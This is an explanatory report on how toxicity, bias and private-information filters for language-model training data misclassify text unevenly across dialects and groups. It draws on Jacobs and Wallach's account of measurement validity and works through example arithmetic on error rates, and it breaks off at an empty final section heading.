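# Measurement bias in filtering AI training data for toxicity, bias and private information

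## Constructs, proxies and the data pipeline

Measurement bias in filtering AI training data is the tendency of filtering tools to misclassify some kinds of text, or text by or about some groups of people, more often than others. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn from a pretraining corpus, a body of text, mostly web pages, that can run to trillions of words. The web contains spam, abuse and people's private details, so developers remove or alter much of its text before training. They use software to do this because there are billions of pages, too many for people to read.

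Toxicity, bias and privacy are constructs, abstract concepts that people cannot observe directly and must infer from something else. To filter for them, a developer needs an operationalisation, a procedure that turns a construct into something countable. The procedure counts a proxy, an observable quantity used in place of the construct. For example, the presence of a word from a list is a proxy for toxicity, and a string of characters around an @ sign is a proxy for private information. The researchers Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this vocabulary from measurement in the social sciences to the study of computational systems.

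What a filter measures can be far from toxicity as it is commonly defined. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) repeats a common definition from earlier work, which counts language as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive people out of a conversation. This definition depends on how a reader reacts, but a filter has to work from the wording alone, because a stored web page has no record of who left and readers differ in what drives them away.

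### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a neighbourhood forum has a page about a street party. The organiser, Denise Carter, gives her street, an email address and a mobile number. One reply praises the singer: "She be killing it every damn time." Another reads: "So good to see other queer families there." A third reads: "Lovely street. It was lovelier before those families moved in."

The page enters the pipeline when a crawler, a program that copies web pages, saves it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full counts for this route, starting with 104 Common Crawl snapshots that held 252.6 billion documents. The first filter uses a blocklist of spam and adult sites to remove every page at those addresses, regardless of the page's text. Further rules drop pages that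 are very short or very long, contain too many symbols, or repeat themselves, so a thread with four brief posts could be removed for its length alone.

Next, a small classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories) estimates each page's language, and the Olmo team kept only pages with English text. Language detection, the earlier rules and some checks on single sentences together cut the pool to 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced it to 9.7 billion.

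The next step is the quality filter, a rule or classifier that keeps text resembling sources its makers regard as good. *Olmo 3* used simple explanations from an online forum and several collections of chatbot conversations and instructions as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. Its quality score therefore measures resemblance to explanations and assistant dialogue, which gossip about a street party mostly lacks. The team sorted pages into 24 topics, ranked them by score within each topic, and drew its training mix from the ranked pages. About 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the initial pool, contributed text to that mix.

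Despite their name, quality filters also select pages by their content. The scoring rubric for the Turkish corpus behind *MoganBert-TR* (2026) always gives gambling and adult pages a zero. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) looks for well-formed Somali with an easily inspected proxy, the number of a page's five-character strings that also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. Its developers acknowledge that they have not validated this score against human judgement at scale, and that it ranks news lower when it contains many Somali proper nouns.

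Toxicity filtering often comes after quality filtering and deduplication, although the main account of the Olmo web pipeline lists no toxicity classifier. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss multilingual model, describes one. The developers took texts already labelled for five kinds of harm and counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of them. They used equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples to train a separate classifier for each of nine languages, then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. They did not run this filter on two collections already selected for educational value, reasoning that the earlier selection made it unnecessary. Those collections therefore rely on a proxy for educational quality instead of a proxy for toxicity.

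The next step is to mask personally identifiable information (PII), meaning details such as names, emails or identity numbers that can identify a person. The treatment of Denise Carter's post depends on the software. The *Apertus* patterns cover email addresses, internet (IP) addresses and international bank account numbers, so her email becomes a placeholder and her mobile number stays. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) masked emails, phone numbers and IP addresses in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a corpus of openly licensed text. Their approach would catch both her email and her mobile number. *The German Commons* (2025) adds bank and card numbers and web addresses to that list. None of the three lists includes people's names. Her name and street would reach the model from all of these corpora, though they are the details in the post that a neighbour with a grudge could use most.

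During training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, and nothing at this stage restores what the filters removed. In evaluation, developers prompt the finished model and score its answers, often with a classifier much like the one that filtered the corpus. This overlap can hide the classifier's errors. If a classifier wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, filtering with it makes the dialect rarer in the corpus, so the model writes less of it and the same classifier rates the model's output as less toxic.

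### The usual instruments

| Construct | Instrument | What it counts or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Blocklist | Presence of a listed word |
| Toxicity | Classifier | Resemblance to text that people labelled toxic |
| Toxicity | Guard model | The verdict of a language model trained to judge whether text is safe, often under a written policy |
| Bias | Word association | How closely group names go with words such as "nurse" or "criminal" |
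| Bias | Sentiment near group names | Positive or negative tone of sentences that mention a group |
| Bias | Stereotype test | Whether a model rates a stereotyped sentence as likelier than the same sentence about another group |
| Private information | Pattern matching | Strings with the shape of an email address, phone number or account number |
| Private information | Name recognition | Words that a trained program tags as names of people or places |

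Word blocklists are the crudest of these and are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for phones, cites the optional bad-words filter of C4, an older and widely used web corpus. Classifiers reflect the judgements of the people who labelled their training examples. Kandpal and colleagues used two classifiers trained on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit that also built the scoring service Perspective API.

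Developers use bias instruments to audit a corpus or test a finished model, but seldom to filter data. Filters still screen for bias, however, because toxicity labels include it. The main training data for the *Apertus* toxicity classifier covers five kinds of harm. Four are forms of bias, concerning race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and ability, and the fifth is violence and abuse. The classifier returns a single score for all five, so users cannot tell from the score whether a text contains an insult or a stereotype.

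Pattern matching works best where the private item has a fixed form. Many identity and card numbers include a check digit, which a formula computes from the other digits, so software can reject most random strings of the right length. *MoganBert-TR* applies such checks to Turkish identity numbers and credit cards. Without them, false alarms are common. *Apertus* left code and mathematics unmasked for this reason, since a software version number such as 10.2.0.1 has the same format as an IP address. Names have no fixed form, so finding them takes a trained program that uses the surrounding words. *The German Commons* used Presidio, a toolkit that can include such a program, but its list of removed items includes only numbers and addresses.

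### Errors and thresholds

An instrument's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of items it should flag but misses. Because the two rates have different denominators, a single accuracy figure can hide a bad result on either. This is likely when one kind of text is rare. For example, if one page in a hundred is toxic, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

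Most classifiers return a score, and a person has to choose the threshold above which a page is removed. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) set a toxicity threshold of 3 for its Portuguese corpus and moved every document that scored higher into a separate subset, which was kept for research and left out of the main training corpus.

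*Apertus* instead removes a fixed share of pages. If one page in a hundred in some language is toxic and the filter removes five, at least four of those five are harmless, however good the classifier is. If ten in a hundred are toxic, at least half of the toxic pages stay. The true proportion of toxic pages in each language determines which error dominates, and nobody has measured it.

The effect of a filter's errors depends on how they are distributed across groups. If a filter wrongly removes one in fifty harmless posts regardless of who wrote them, the corpus shrinks slightly and its composition stays about the same. This is random error, and it evens out over many posts. If the filter instead wrongly removes one in fifty harmless posts from most writers but one in ten from writers of a particular dialect, the error is differential, meaning that its rate differs between groups. Collecting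 more posts does not correct differential error, because each new batch loses the same disproportionate share.

### Why wording misleads in both directions

The replies on the forum page show how differential error can arise. "She be killing it every damn time" is in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans. The unconjugated "be" marks a habit, so the sentence praises her for singing superbly as a rule, not just tonight. A blocklist that includes "killing" or "damn" removes the post anyway. A classifier can make the same mistake less visibly if its training examples held little AAE, or if the people who labelled them misread it.

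"Queer" was an insult for decades, but many of the people it targeted now use it for themselves without hostile meaning, which makes it a reclaimed slur. A word list contains no information about who is speaking, so it treats the greeting to other queer families the same way as abuse and removes text written by the group it is supposed to protect.

The remark about the street having been lovelier before those families moved in is implicit hate, which is hostility expressed without slurs or other openly abusive words. No blocklist will catch it, because every word in it is polite. A classifier might, if its training examples included similar remarks. But if the classifier gives the praise for the singer a higher score than the remark about the neighbours, a stricter threshold won't solve the problem, because any threshold that removes the remark also removes the praise. Only a different instrument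 or different training examples can change the order of the scores.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the detail above comes from projects that publish their corpora or their code. Companies with leading commercial models disclose far less, even in the European Union, where the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker has since listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still lack one.

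Developers have published more documents about their training data, but these contain little more information about filters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers" among the measures that may be used to remove illegal content. (Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.) For personal information, it refers only to "advanced data filtering processes". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has one sentence on the subject, which gives "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as examples. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, is slightly more specific about what is filtered, which may include pornographic and violent content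 and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse. None of the three gives a working definition of harmful text, a threshold or an error rate, either overall or by dialect or group.

The template partly explains this, because it covers the removal of illegal content and most rude or prejudiced text is legal. A company could answer every question fully without mentioning its toxicity filter.

Other documents add little detail on filtering. The data section of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, names one filter for web text, which removes auto-generated and templated pages, and mentions none for toxicity or private information. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires disclosures about training data in 12 categories, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). In response, OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code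 Section 3111* states that the company takes steps to reduce personal information and that some may remain. An Anthropic privacy notice acknowledges that the company's training material incidentally contains names and contact details, but the paragraph headed "Gathering and filtering training material" describes no filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, had already found a drift towards generic descriptions across 55 technical reports.

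Outside researchers can therefore measure errors in published word lists, downloadable classifiers and open corpora, but not in the filters behind GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The companies have not disclosed enough to show whether those filters are much better than the public ones or share their faults.

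## Jacobs and Wallach's account of measurement validity

To call a filter's decision an error, someone has to know the right decision. An identity number can be checked against the records of the office that issued it, but no such record exists for whether a forum reply is toxic. Developers usually compare the filter with labels from paid readers instead. Those labels are also measurements, though, and they can be wrong in the same places as the filter. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, set out ways to examine a measure when there are no known correct answers to compare it with.

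Jacobs and Wallach's main claim is that many of the harms discussed in the research literature on algorithmic fairness result directly from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same thing, which makes the mismatch hard to notice. Their examples come from welfare offices, schools, courts and hospitals. They do not discuss toxicity filters, so this report applies their account to a new case when it asks about toxicity scores.

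### True values and errors

Most measurements of a construct rest on two sets of assumptions. A measurement model links the construct to something observable, such as income. A measurement error model describes how the recorded value of a quantity differs from its true value.

Height shows how an error model works. If a person's true height is h, Jacobs and Wallach write the nth reading from a ruler as

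ĥₙ = h + εₙ

which is the true value plus an error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, they cancel out, and the average of many readings approaches h. Heights on dating websites are different. Both men and women overstate them, but men do so more often and by more. If men's reports run b centimetres too high on average, the average of a thousand such reports is still about b centimetres too high, so the error is differential.

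Measuring socioeconomic status requires both a measurement model and an error model. The simplest measurement model sets status equal to income (s = i), and the simplest error model sets true income equal to recorded income (î = i). Combining them gives s = î, which shows neither assumption. The first assumption fails for an artist with large savings and a small income. The second failed in the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up wages over a rolling month. Someone who received a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

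The developer of a toxicity classifier also makes two assumptions: that a text's toxicity equals the share of readers who would call it toxic, and that the classifier's score equals that share. Better engineering can make the second assumption more accurate, but not the first.

### Health-care costs as a proxy for need

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed a health-care model that shows how much damage the first kind of assumption can do. American hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex conditions, and use software to find the patients who would benefit most. The software's designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, used the cost of care as a proxy for need, and trained a model to predict each patient's future costs from past costs.

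Costs depend on how ill a patient is and how much care the patient can get. Black patients had received less care than white patients with similar needs, which Jacobs and Wallach attribute to structural racism. Their care had therefore cost less, so the model ranked them as less needy. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. When Obermeyer's team compared Black and white patients with the same predicted costs, the Black patients were in worse health.

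Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have put these patients too low on the list, and the usual test of accuracy on unseen cases would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a toxicity classifier can reproduce its labellers' judgements perfectly and still misjudge African American English if the labellers misjudged it.

### Reliability

Jacobs and Wallach begin with reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results. They focus on test-retest reliability, the extent to which measurements stay the same over time when the construct has not changed. Their example is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model inferred his effectiveness from his pupils' test results and scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

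A toxicity score is reliable if the same reply gets the same score after the classifier is updated, or when a crawler saves the page again with a different header. A change in score is not always an error, because constructs such as toxicity can also change. If the score for the word "queer" had stayed the same for fifty years, it would be reliable but out of date.

The paper leaves out inter-rater reliability, which is how much different people agree when judging the same item, because it is less immediately relevant to quantitative methods. The omission is reasonable for hospital costs but leaves a gap for toxicity, since most toxicity classifiers learn from people's judgements.

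### Seven aspects of validity

Validity is the degree to which measurements mean what people take them to mean and are fit for their use. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, and they divide the evidence for it into seven aspects.

Face validity is the extent to which a measure's results look plausible. It is subjective and proves little by itself, but a measure without it is unlikely to do well on the other six. A developer might check a toxicity score for face validity in an afternoon by sorting a few hundred pages by score and seeing whether those near the top look more toxic than those near the bottom.

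Content validity is the extent to which the operationalisation captures the whole substance of the construct. It has three parts. The first is contestedness, or whether people disagree about what the construct is. The second, substantive validity, requires a measure to include all the observable properties that belong to the construct and no others. The American risk score COMPAS, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, falls short here because it counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, even though some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. The third, structural validity, is whether the measure combines those properties correctly.

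A developer could ask all three questions about a toxicity score: which meaning of toxicity it represents, whether it responds to polite hostility but not to dialect, and whether it combines different kinds of harm sensibly. The *Apertus* labelling rule gave a text with a trace of one kind of harm the same label as a text with a great deal of all five.

The psychologist Samuel Messick had already named two ways a measure can fail to match its construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he used "construct underrepresentation" for a test that is too narrow and "construct-irrelevant variance" for one that also measures something else, such as a history test that poor readers fail because the questions are hard to read. A blocklist can have both faults. It is too narrow if it passes the remark about "those families", and if it also removes the praise for the singer, it is measuring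 dialect or swearing as well.

Convergent validity is the extent to which a measurement agrees with other, already validated measurements of the same construct. A new measure should differ slightly from an old one, in a way someone can explain, because a measure that matches exactly is probably unnecessary. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score from a model that rates teachers by their pupils' results, although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all praised her work. A developer could compare a toxicity score with the verdicts of experienced moderators, if someone had validated those verdicts first.

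That condition is important. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other scores based on arrests, because all of them share the same flaw. A little algebra shows why. Suppose two toxicity classifiers learned from the same labellers, who often misread African American English. Each score is the true toxicity t, plus a shared error b, plus an error of its own:

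m₁ = t + b + e₁
m₂ = t + b + e₂

The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂. The shared error cancels out, so comparing the two classifiers cannot reveal it, however large it is.

Discriminant validity concerns whether a measure accidentally picks up a different construct. Two measurements should correlate only as far as their constructs do. In the United States, a measure of socioeconomic status would be suspect if it had no correlation with race or correlated perfectly with gender. The 18% figure suggested a problem of this kind, because Black Americans have worse health on average and a measure of need should, if anything, have selected more of them. An auditor could test a toxicity measure by writing the same message in African American English and in standard English and comparing the scores. A correlation between high scores and mentions of Muslims or gay people is harder to interpret,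 because these groups attract a lot of abuse online and a good measure would show some correlation too.

Predictive validity is the extent to which measurements predict other things that should be related to the construct but were not used to create the measure. Testing it differs from the usual test of a classifier, which compares its output on new examples with more labels of the same kind. Obermeyer's team tested predictive validity by comparing predicted costs with patients' actual health. Toxicity is commonly defined as language likely to make someone leave a discussion, so a similar test could check whether people leave more often after replies with high scores, and whether this holds for different groups of readers.

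Hypothesis validity is the extent to which measurements support substantial hypotheses about the construct. For example, people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, so a good measure of status should reflect that. Jacobs and Wallach admit that hypothesis validity is not clearly distinct from predictive validity, and some researchers merge the two. If a forum's moderators had good independent evidence that the forum grew more hostile after they relaxed its rules, a developer could check whether the forum's toxicity scores rose over the same period.

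Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Standing height is a good measure, but a kitchen designer who sets the counter by it may make the counter useless to someone in a wheelchair. Where school districts used the teacher scores to decide who kept their jobs, teachers had a reason to teach to the test. For a toxicity score, assessing consequential validity means asking whose writing a developer removes by filtering out every page above the threshold, and what the model then fails to learn.

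### Where the ideas came from

Most of these aspects are much older than machine learning. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of construct validity in 1955. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other constructs and with observations. Researchers test a measure by checking whether those relations hold. Messick later combined the different kinds of validity into one concept and added the consequences of testing. Jacobs and Wallach combined this work with similar ideas from education and political science.

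Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler rival theory, in which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the main theories as guides to testing the abilities of language models, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. He argues that the causal theory requires researchers to show that something like "reasoning" exists inside a model, and that Messick's approach gives them little help in working out what the construct is.

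Toxicity raises the same difficulty, since it is unclear in what sense a text's toxicity exists apart from how people react to it. An auditor can still use the causal theory to test a toxicity score by changing only the dialect of a message. If the score rises, the change in dialect caused the rise, not hostility.

### Disputes about values

Some constructs are essentially contested, meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. *Measurement and Fairness* uses fairness as its main example. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that equal shares of the Black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend, so the rating meant the same thing for both groups.

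Both statements can be true. For example, a tool might have the same error rates in two groups of 100 defendants, flagging 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. If 50 people in the first group will reoffend, the tool flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are right. If 20 people in the second group will reoffend, it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so only half are right. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise both its error rates and the share of its flags that are right.

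Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a choice between values. When experts present it as a question about formulas, they hide the choice from the people it affects. By contrast, a dispute about how best to measure one agreed meaning of fairness is technical.

People disagree about toxicity in the same way. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), courts, platforms, datasets and researchers use overlapping but different notions of toxic, hateful and abusive speech. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) contrast a definition of hate speech as speech that promotes violence with a definition of it as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. The remark about "those families" is harmless under the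 first definition and arguably hateful under the second. Two teams that chose different definitions could report different false negative rates for the same classifier, and more testing would not show which team was right.

Group membership is also often a contested construct. Jacobs and Wallach recommend asking people for their own race or gender, and warn that inferring it from other data is likely to cause harm. Web pages rarely state the author's race or dialect, so an auditor who wants error rates for African American English across a large corpus will usually need a second classifier to identify the dialect. That classifier's mistakes affect the error rates the auditor measures.

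### From the word "toxicity" to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), including Jacobs, expanded the 2024 paper into *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They adapted a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The framework divides measurement into four levels, so that people can debate a definition separately from the software that applies it.

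The first level is the background concept, which includes everything people mean by a word. Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that names the observable features to look for. They then build instruments, such as guidelines for labellers or a classifier, and apply them to texts to produce measurements. The table applies the four levels to toxicity, using a definition invented for this example.

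| Level | Toxicity in a filter for forum pages |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Rudeness, swearing, insults, threats, hatred of a group, anything that drives people out of a discussion |
| Systematised concept | Text that threatens someone, insults a person in the discussion, or presents a social group as inferior or unwelcome. Swearing at nobody does not count, nor does a reclaimed slur |
| Instruments | Written guidelines, labellers trained to follow them, a classifier trained on their labels, and a threshold |
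| Measurements | A score for each reply, and a decision to keep or remove it |

Under this definition, the remark about "those families" is toxic because it presents them as unwelcome, while the praise for the singer is harmless because its "damn" is aimed at nobody. If the classifier scores the praise higher, the error is in the classifier. If the developer had defined toxicity as the presence of offensive words, the same scores could have matched the definition, and the definition would need to change.

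The definition in the table can also be hard to apply, because whether "queer" is a reclaimed slur depends on who is writing, and a stored page may not include that information. Wallach and colleagues expect such difficulties and note that researchers often have to revise a definition after trying to build an instrument for it.

Jacobs and Wallach use the example of text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then list linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The measurement is the number of times these patterns occur. Even this simple sum is a theoretical choice. A toxicity filter that used it would rate a long page with three mild insults as more toxic than a short page with one death threat.

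Researchers can then apply the seven aspects of validity to the definition and the instrument separately. In the demeaning-text example, people with disabilities might object that the definition omits the practice of calling them "inspirational", which the team had encountered in its own work in industry. That is a fault in the definition, whereas a bug that left one pattern out of the total would be a fault in the instrument. As an example of a harmful consequence, Wallach and colleagues describe a company that suppresses everything its instrument marks as demeaning. It might block answers to members of these groups who had asked for help in writing about their own lives.

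Jacobs and Wallach add that a measure validated in one setting may not be valid in another. This matters for filtering because developers often train toxicity classifiers on short online comments and then apply them to web pages of every kind, including news reports and novels.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping whose creators left paid workers to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Jigsaw's toxicity scorer. Jigsaw tied toxicity to a disputed effect on readers and never fixed the scope of its categories, which left the construct too vague to validate. Some researchers then used the toxicity scores to measure hate speech or political incivility without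 acknowledging the difference.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) followed a better sequence by defining a scale before measuring anything. The scale runs from positive statements about identity, through counterspeech, neutral speech and hate speech, to calls for genocide. The greeting to "other queer families" belongs at the opposite end of this scale from abuse.

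### Whether consequences belong in validity

One criticism of this tradition concerns consequential validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) argues that Messick's theory combined the question of what a score means with the question of whether it should be used for a particular purpose, although the two need different evidence. He borrows an example from an earlier critic, William Mehrens, in which the results of treating prostate cancer do not show whether the blood test used to detect it was accurate. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single overall judgement of meaning and use that Messick described.

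He allows a rare exception, in which a test's consequences do show that the construct was wrongly specified. In one experiment, men packed golf balls more slowly than women because the assembly line was so close that their longer arms got in the way. The men's poor results showed that the test was partly measuring arm length.

Messick himself distinguished between harms caused by a faulty measure and harms that follow from an accurate one, and he regarded the second kind as social policy problems. He also warned against treating consequences as a separate type of validity called "consequential validity". Jacobs and Wallach use that name but keep it as one aspect of construct validity. *where my social justice warriors at* (2019), a blog post from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), defends including consequences on the ground that test-takers have the most at stake. Its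 author found only 16 studies since 1999 that examined social consequences, so the broader definition had apparently done little to change what researchers studied.

Cizek's distinction is useful for filtering. If a filter removes the praise for the singer, the score was wrong. If a filter correctly removes every threat from a corpus and the resulting model cannot recognise threats, the scores were right but deleting the text was a mistake. A better classifier would help only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to check both what the filter removed and what the model learned, whether or not this work counts as validation.

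### Cost and the lack of a pass mark

Jacobs and Wallach concede that assessing validity can take a lot of time. Wallach and colleagues say that developers who lack the time or budget to consult social scientists can still use the framework, but that consulting them is wise when the stakes are high. They also argue that a labelled dataset is not enough for validation, because it tests only one narrow kind of validity.

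Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tried to reduce the effort by having a language model write the definitions. One of their two concepts was hate-based rhetoric. They compared a definition generated from a single prompt, one written by a team of AI agents that reviewed the literature and simulated a panel of experts, and one that the researchers had adapted from published work.

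An expert gave all three definitions 1 out of 5 for clarity. The two AI-written definitions each scored 3 for detail and 2 for how easily someone could turn them into a measure, while the adapted one scored 1 on both. Some entries in the AI-written definitions were circular, such as one that explained race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. The evidence is limited because each concept had only one expert judge, both judges were co-authors, and the model was OpenAI's o3, which newer models have far surpassed.

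Each expert spent about 15 hours on the evaluation. That is a serious burden for a small academic project but a modest one for a company that will apply a single definition to billions of pages.

A harder problem is that the framework sets no threshold for validity. Wallach and colleagues say that deciding when a measure is valid enough is one of the trickiest parts of the process and has no definitive answer, though high-stakes uses demand stronger evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that construct validity can improve the testing of language models only if researchers apply formal statistical models to the results. Having seven headings without numbers does make it easy for a developer to report only the favourable evidence. Statistical models would make the reporting stricter, but someone would still have to decide whether the remark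 about "those families" should count as toxic.

### Who decides the definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that a written definition lets people without technical training take part in that decision. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues tried this with 23 people in six two-hour workshops in New York, described in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (2026). The participants examined an existing definition of erasure, which roughly means speech that disempowers a social group by denying or flattening differences. An example is "There's no such thing as" followed by the name of a group.

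Most of the definition held up, but the participants found gaps in it. Several wanted to know who was speaking before they judged a sentence. Some saw erasure in a pattern across many answers, such as a chatbot writing only heterosexual love stories, even if each story is harmless. A filter that scores pages one at a time cannot detect such a pattern.

The workshops did not fully settle who should decide what counts as erasure. Some participants regarded dismissive labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" as erasure, while the researchers noted that these refer to political positions rather than marginalised groups. The researchers had invited participants to test and refine the definition but did not give them full authority over it. The group was small, leaned liberal and was mostly aged 25 to 34, so a different group might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

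In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) accept the case for construct validity but doubt that better measurement is enough. They cite a review of 445 tests for language models, more than half of which relied on a contested definition or none at all. They argue that such tests keep their authority partly because high scores bring companies prestige and customers. One of their examples is RealToxicityPrompts, which uses Perspective API to score a model's output and became a standard test despite its known biases. Wallach and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that understanding a problem better does not automatically improve policy or practice.

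## How unequal error rates change a filtered dataset

Even when people agree on what counts as toxic, a filter makes mistakes, and simple arithmetic shows what those mistakes do to a corpus. The calculation needs three numbers for each group of texts: the true share of toxic documents (p), the share of toxic documents that the filter flags (the true positive rate, or TPR), and the false positive rate (FPR). Together they give the share of the group that the filter removes:

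flagged rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

When toxic text is rare, even a low false positive rate can make many of the flags wrong, because most documents are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) uses the same formula to estimate how often Pinterest users see posts that break the platform's rules. If one view in a thousand goes to such a post, a false positive rate of one in a thousand makes about half of all flags wrong.

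### A corpus of a million documents

The numbers in this example are invented. (*Data Caricatures*, a 2025 audit, evaluates 16 real filters on African American English.) A corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 are in language variety B and the rest in variety A. In each variety, 5% of documents are toxic. The filter catches 80% of toxic text in A and 60% in B, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless text in A and 10% in B. The flagged rates are:

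A: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059

B: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.125

| | Variety A | Variety B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents at the start | 980,000 | 20,000 |
| Toxic, removed | 39,200 | 600 |
| Toxic, kept | 9,800 | 400 |
| Harmless, removed | 18,620 | 1,900 |
| Harmless, kept | 912,380 | 17,100 |
| Share removed | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Mistakes among removals | 32% | 76% |
| Toxic share of what remains | 1.1% | 2.3% |

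B's share of the corpus falls only from 2% to 1.86%, but the filter has removed one in ten of B's harmless documents, and 76% of the documents it removed from B were harmless. If these mistakes fall mainly on the documents with the most dialect features, the training data loses more of the dialect than the number of removed documents indicates.

The remaining B text is also about twice as toxic as the remaining A text, although both were equally toxic at the start. The filter therefore removes too much of B and protects its speakers too little. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found both failures in PolyGuard, an open guard model. In Arabic it flagged 69.0% of harmless test sentences that resembled hate, the highest rate among 11 languages. It also missed 15.9% of implicit hate in Arabic, more than in any other language except Hindi written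 in Latin script. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour, but this test used public sentences and openly licensed models.

Overall accuracy does not show these effects. The filter makes the right decision on 969,280 documents, which makes it 96.9% accurate overall, but it is only 88.5% accurate within B. A filter that treated A in the same way and deleted every document in B would still be 95.3% accurate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem for researchers who analyse machine-labelled data, whose conclusions can be biased if they ignore label errors, even when more than 90% of the labels are correct.

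### Estimating toxicity from flags

An auditor who only counted flags would conclude that B was about twice as toxic as A before filtering. Rearranging the formula corrects this, provided the auditor knows the error rates:

p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For B, the formula gives (12.5 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 5%, which is the true figure. But developers often know only the error rates for the whole corpus, which are 79.6% and 2.16% here. With those rates, the formula estimates B's toxicity at 13.4%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 12.5%.

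*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) found the same problem in real text. It compared how often party manifestos and news articles appeal to 19 values, such as security and achievement. Corrections that assumed equal error rates in both kinds of text exaggerated the differences by up to 3.9 times. For one value, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences but 2.8% of news sentences.

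Their best estimates of differences between languages came from correcting the classifier with human labels for documents in each language. For the clearest differences, about 20 labeled documents per language were enough to improve on simple counts. Measuring toxicity would take more, since 20 random documents from B would contain one toxic document on average. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting an error rate of 20% in one variety, when the others have 10%, takes about 200 test cases per variety. An auditor would have to read about 4,000 random documents from B to find 200 toxic ones.

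### Several filters in a row

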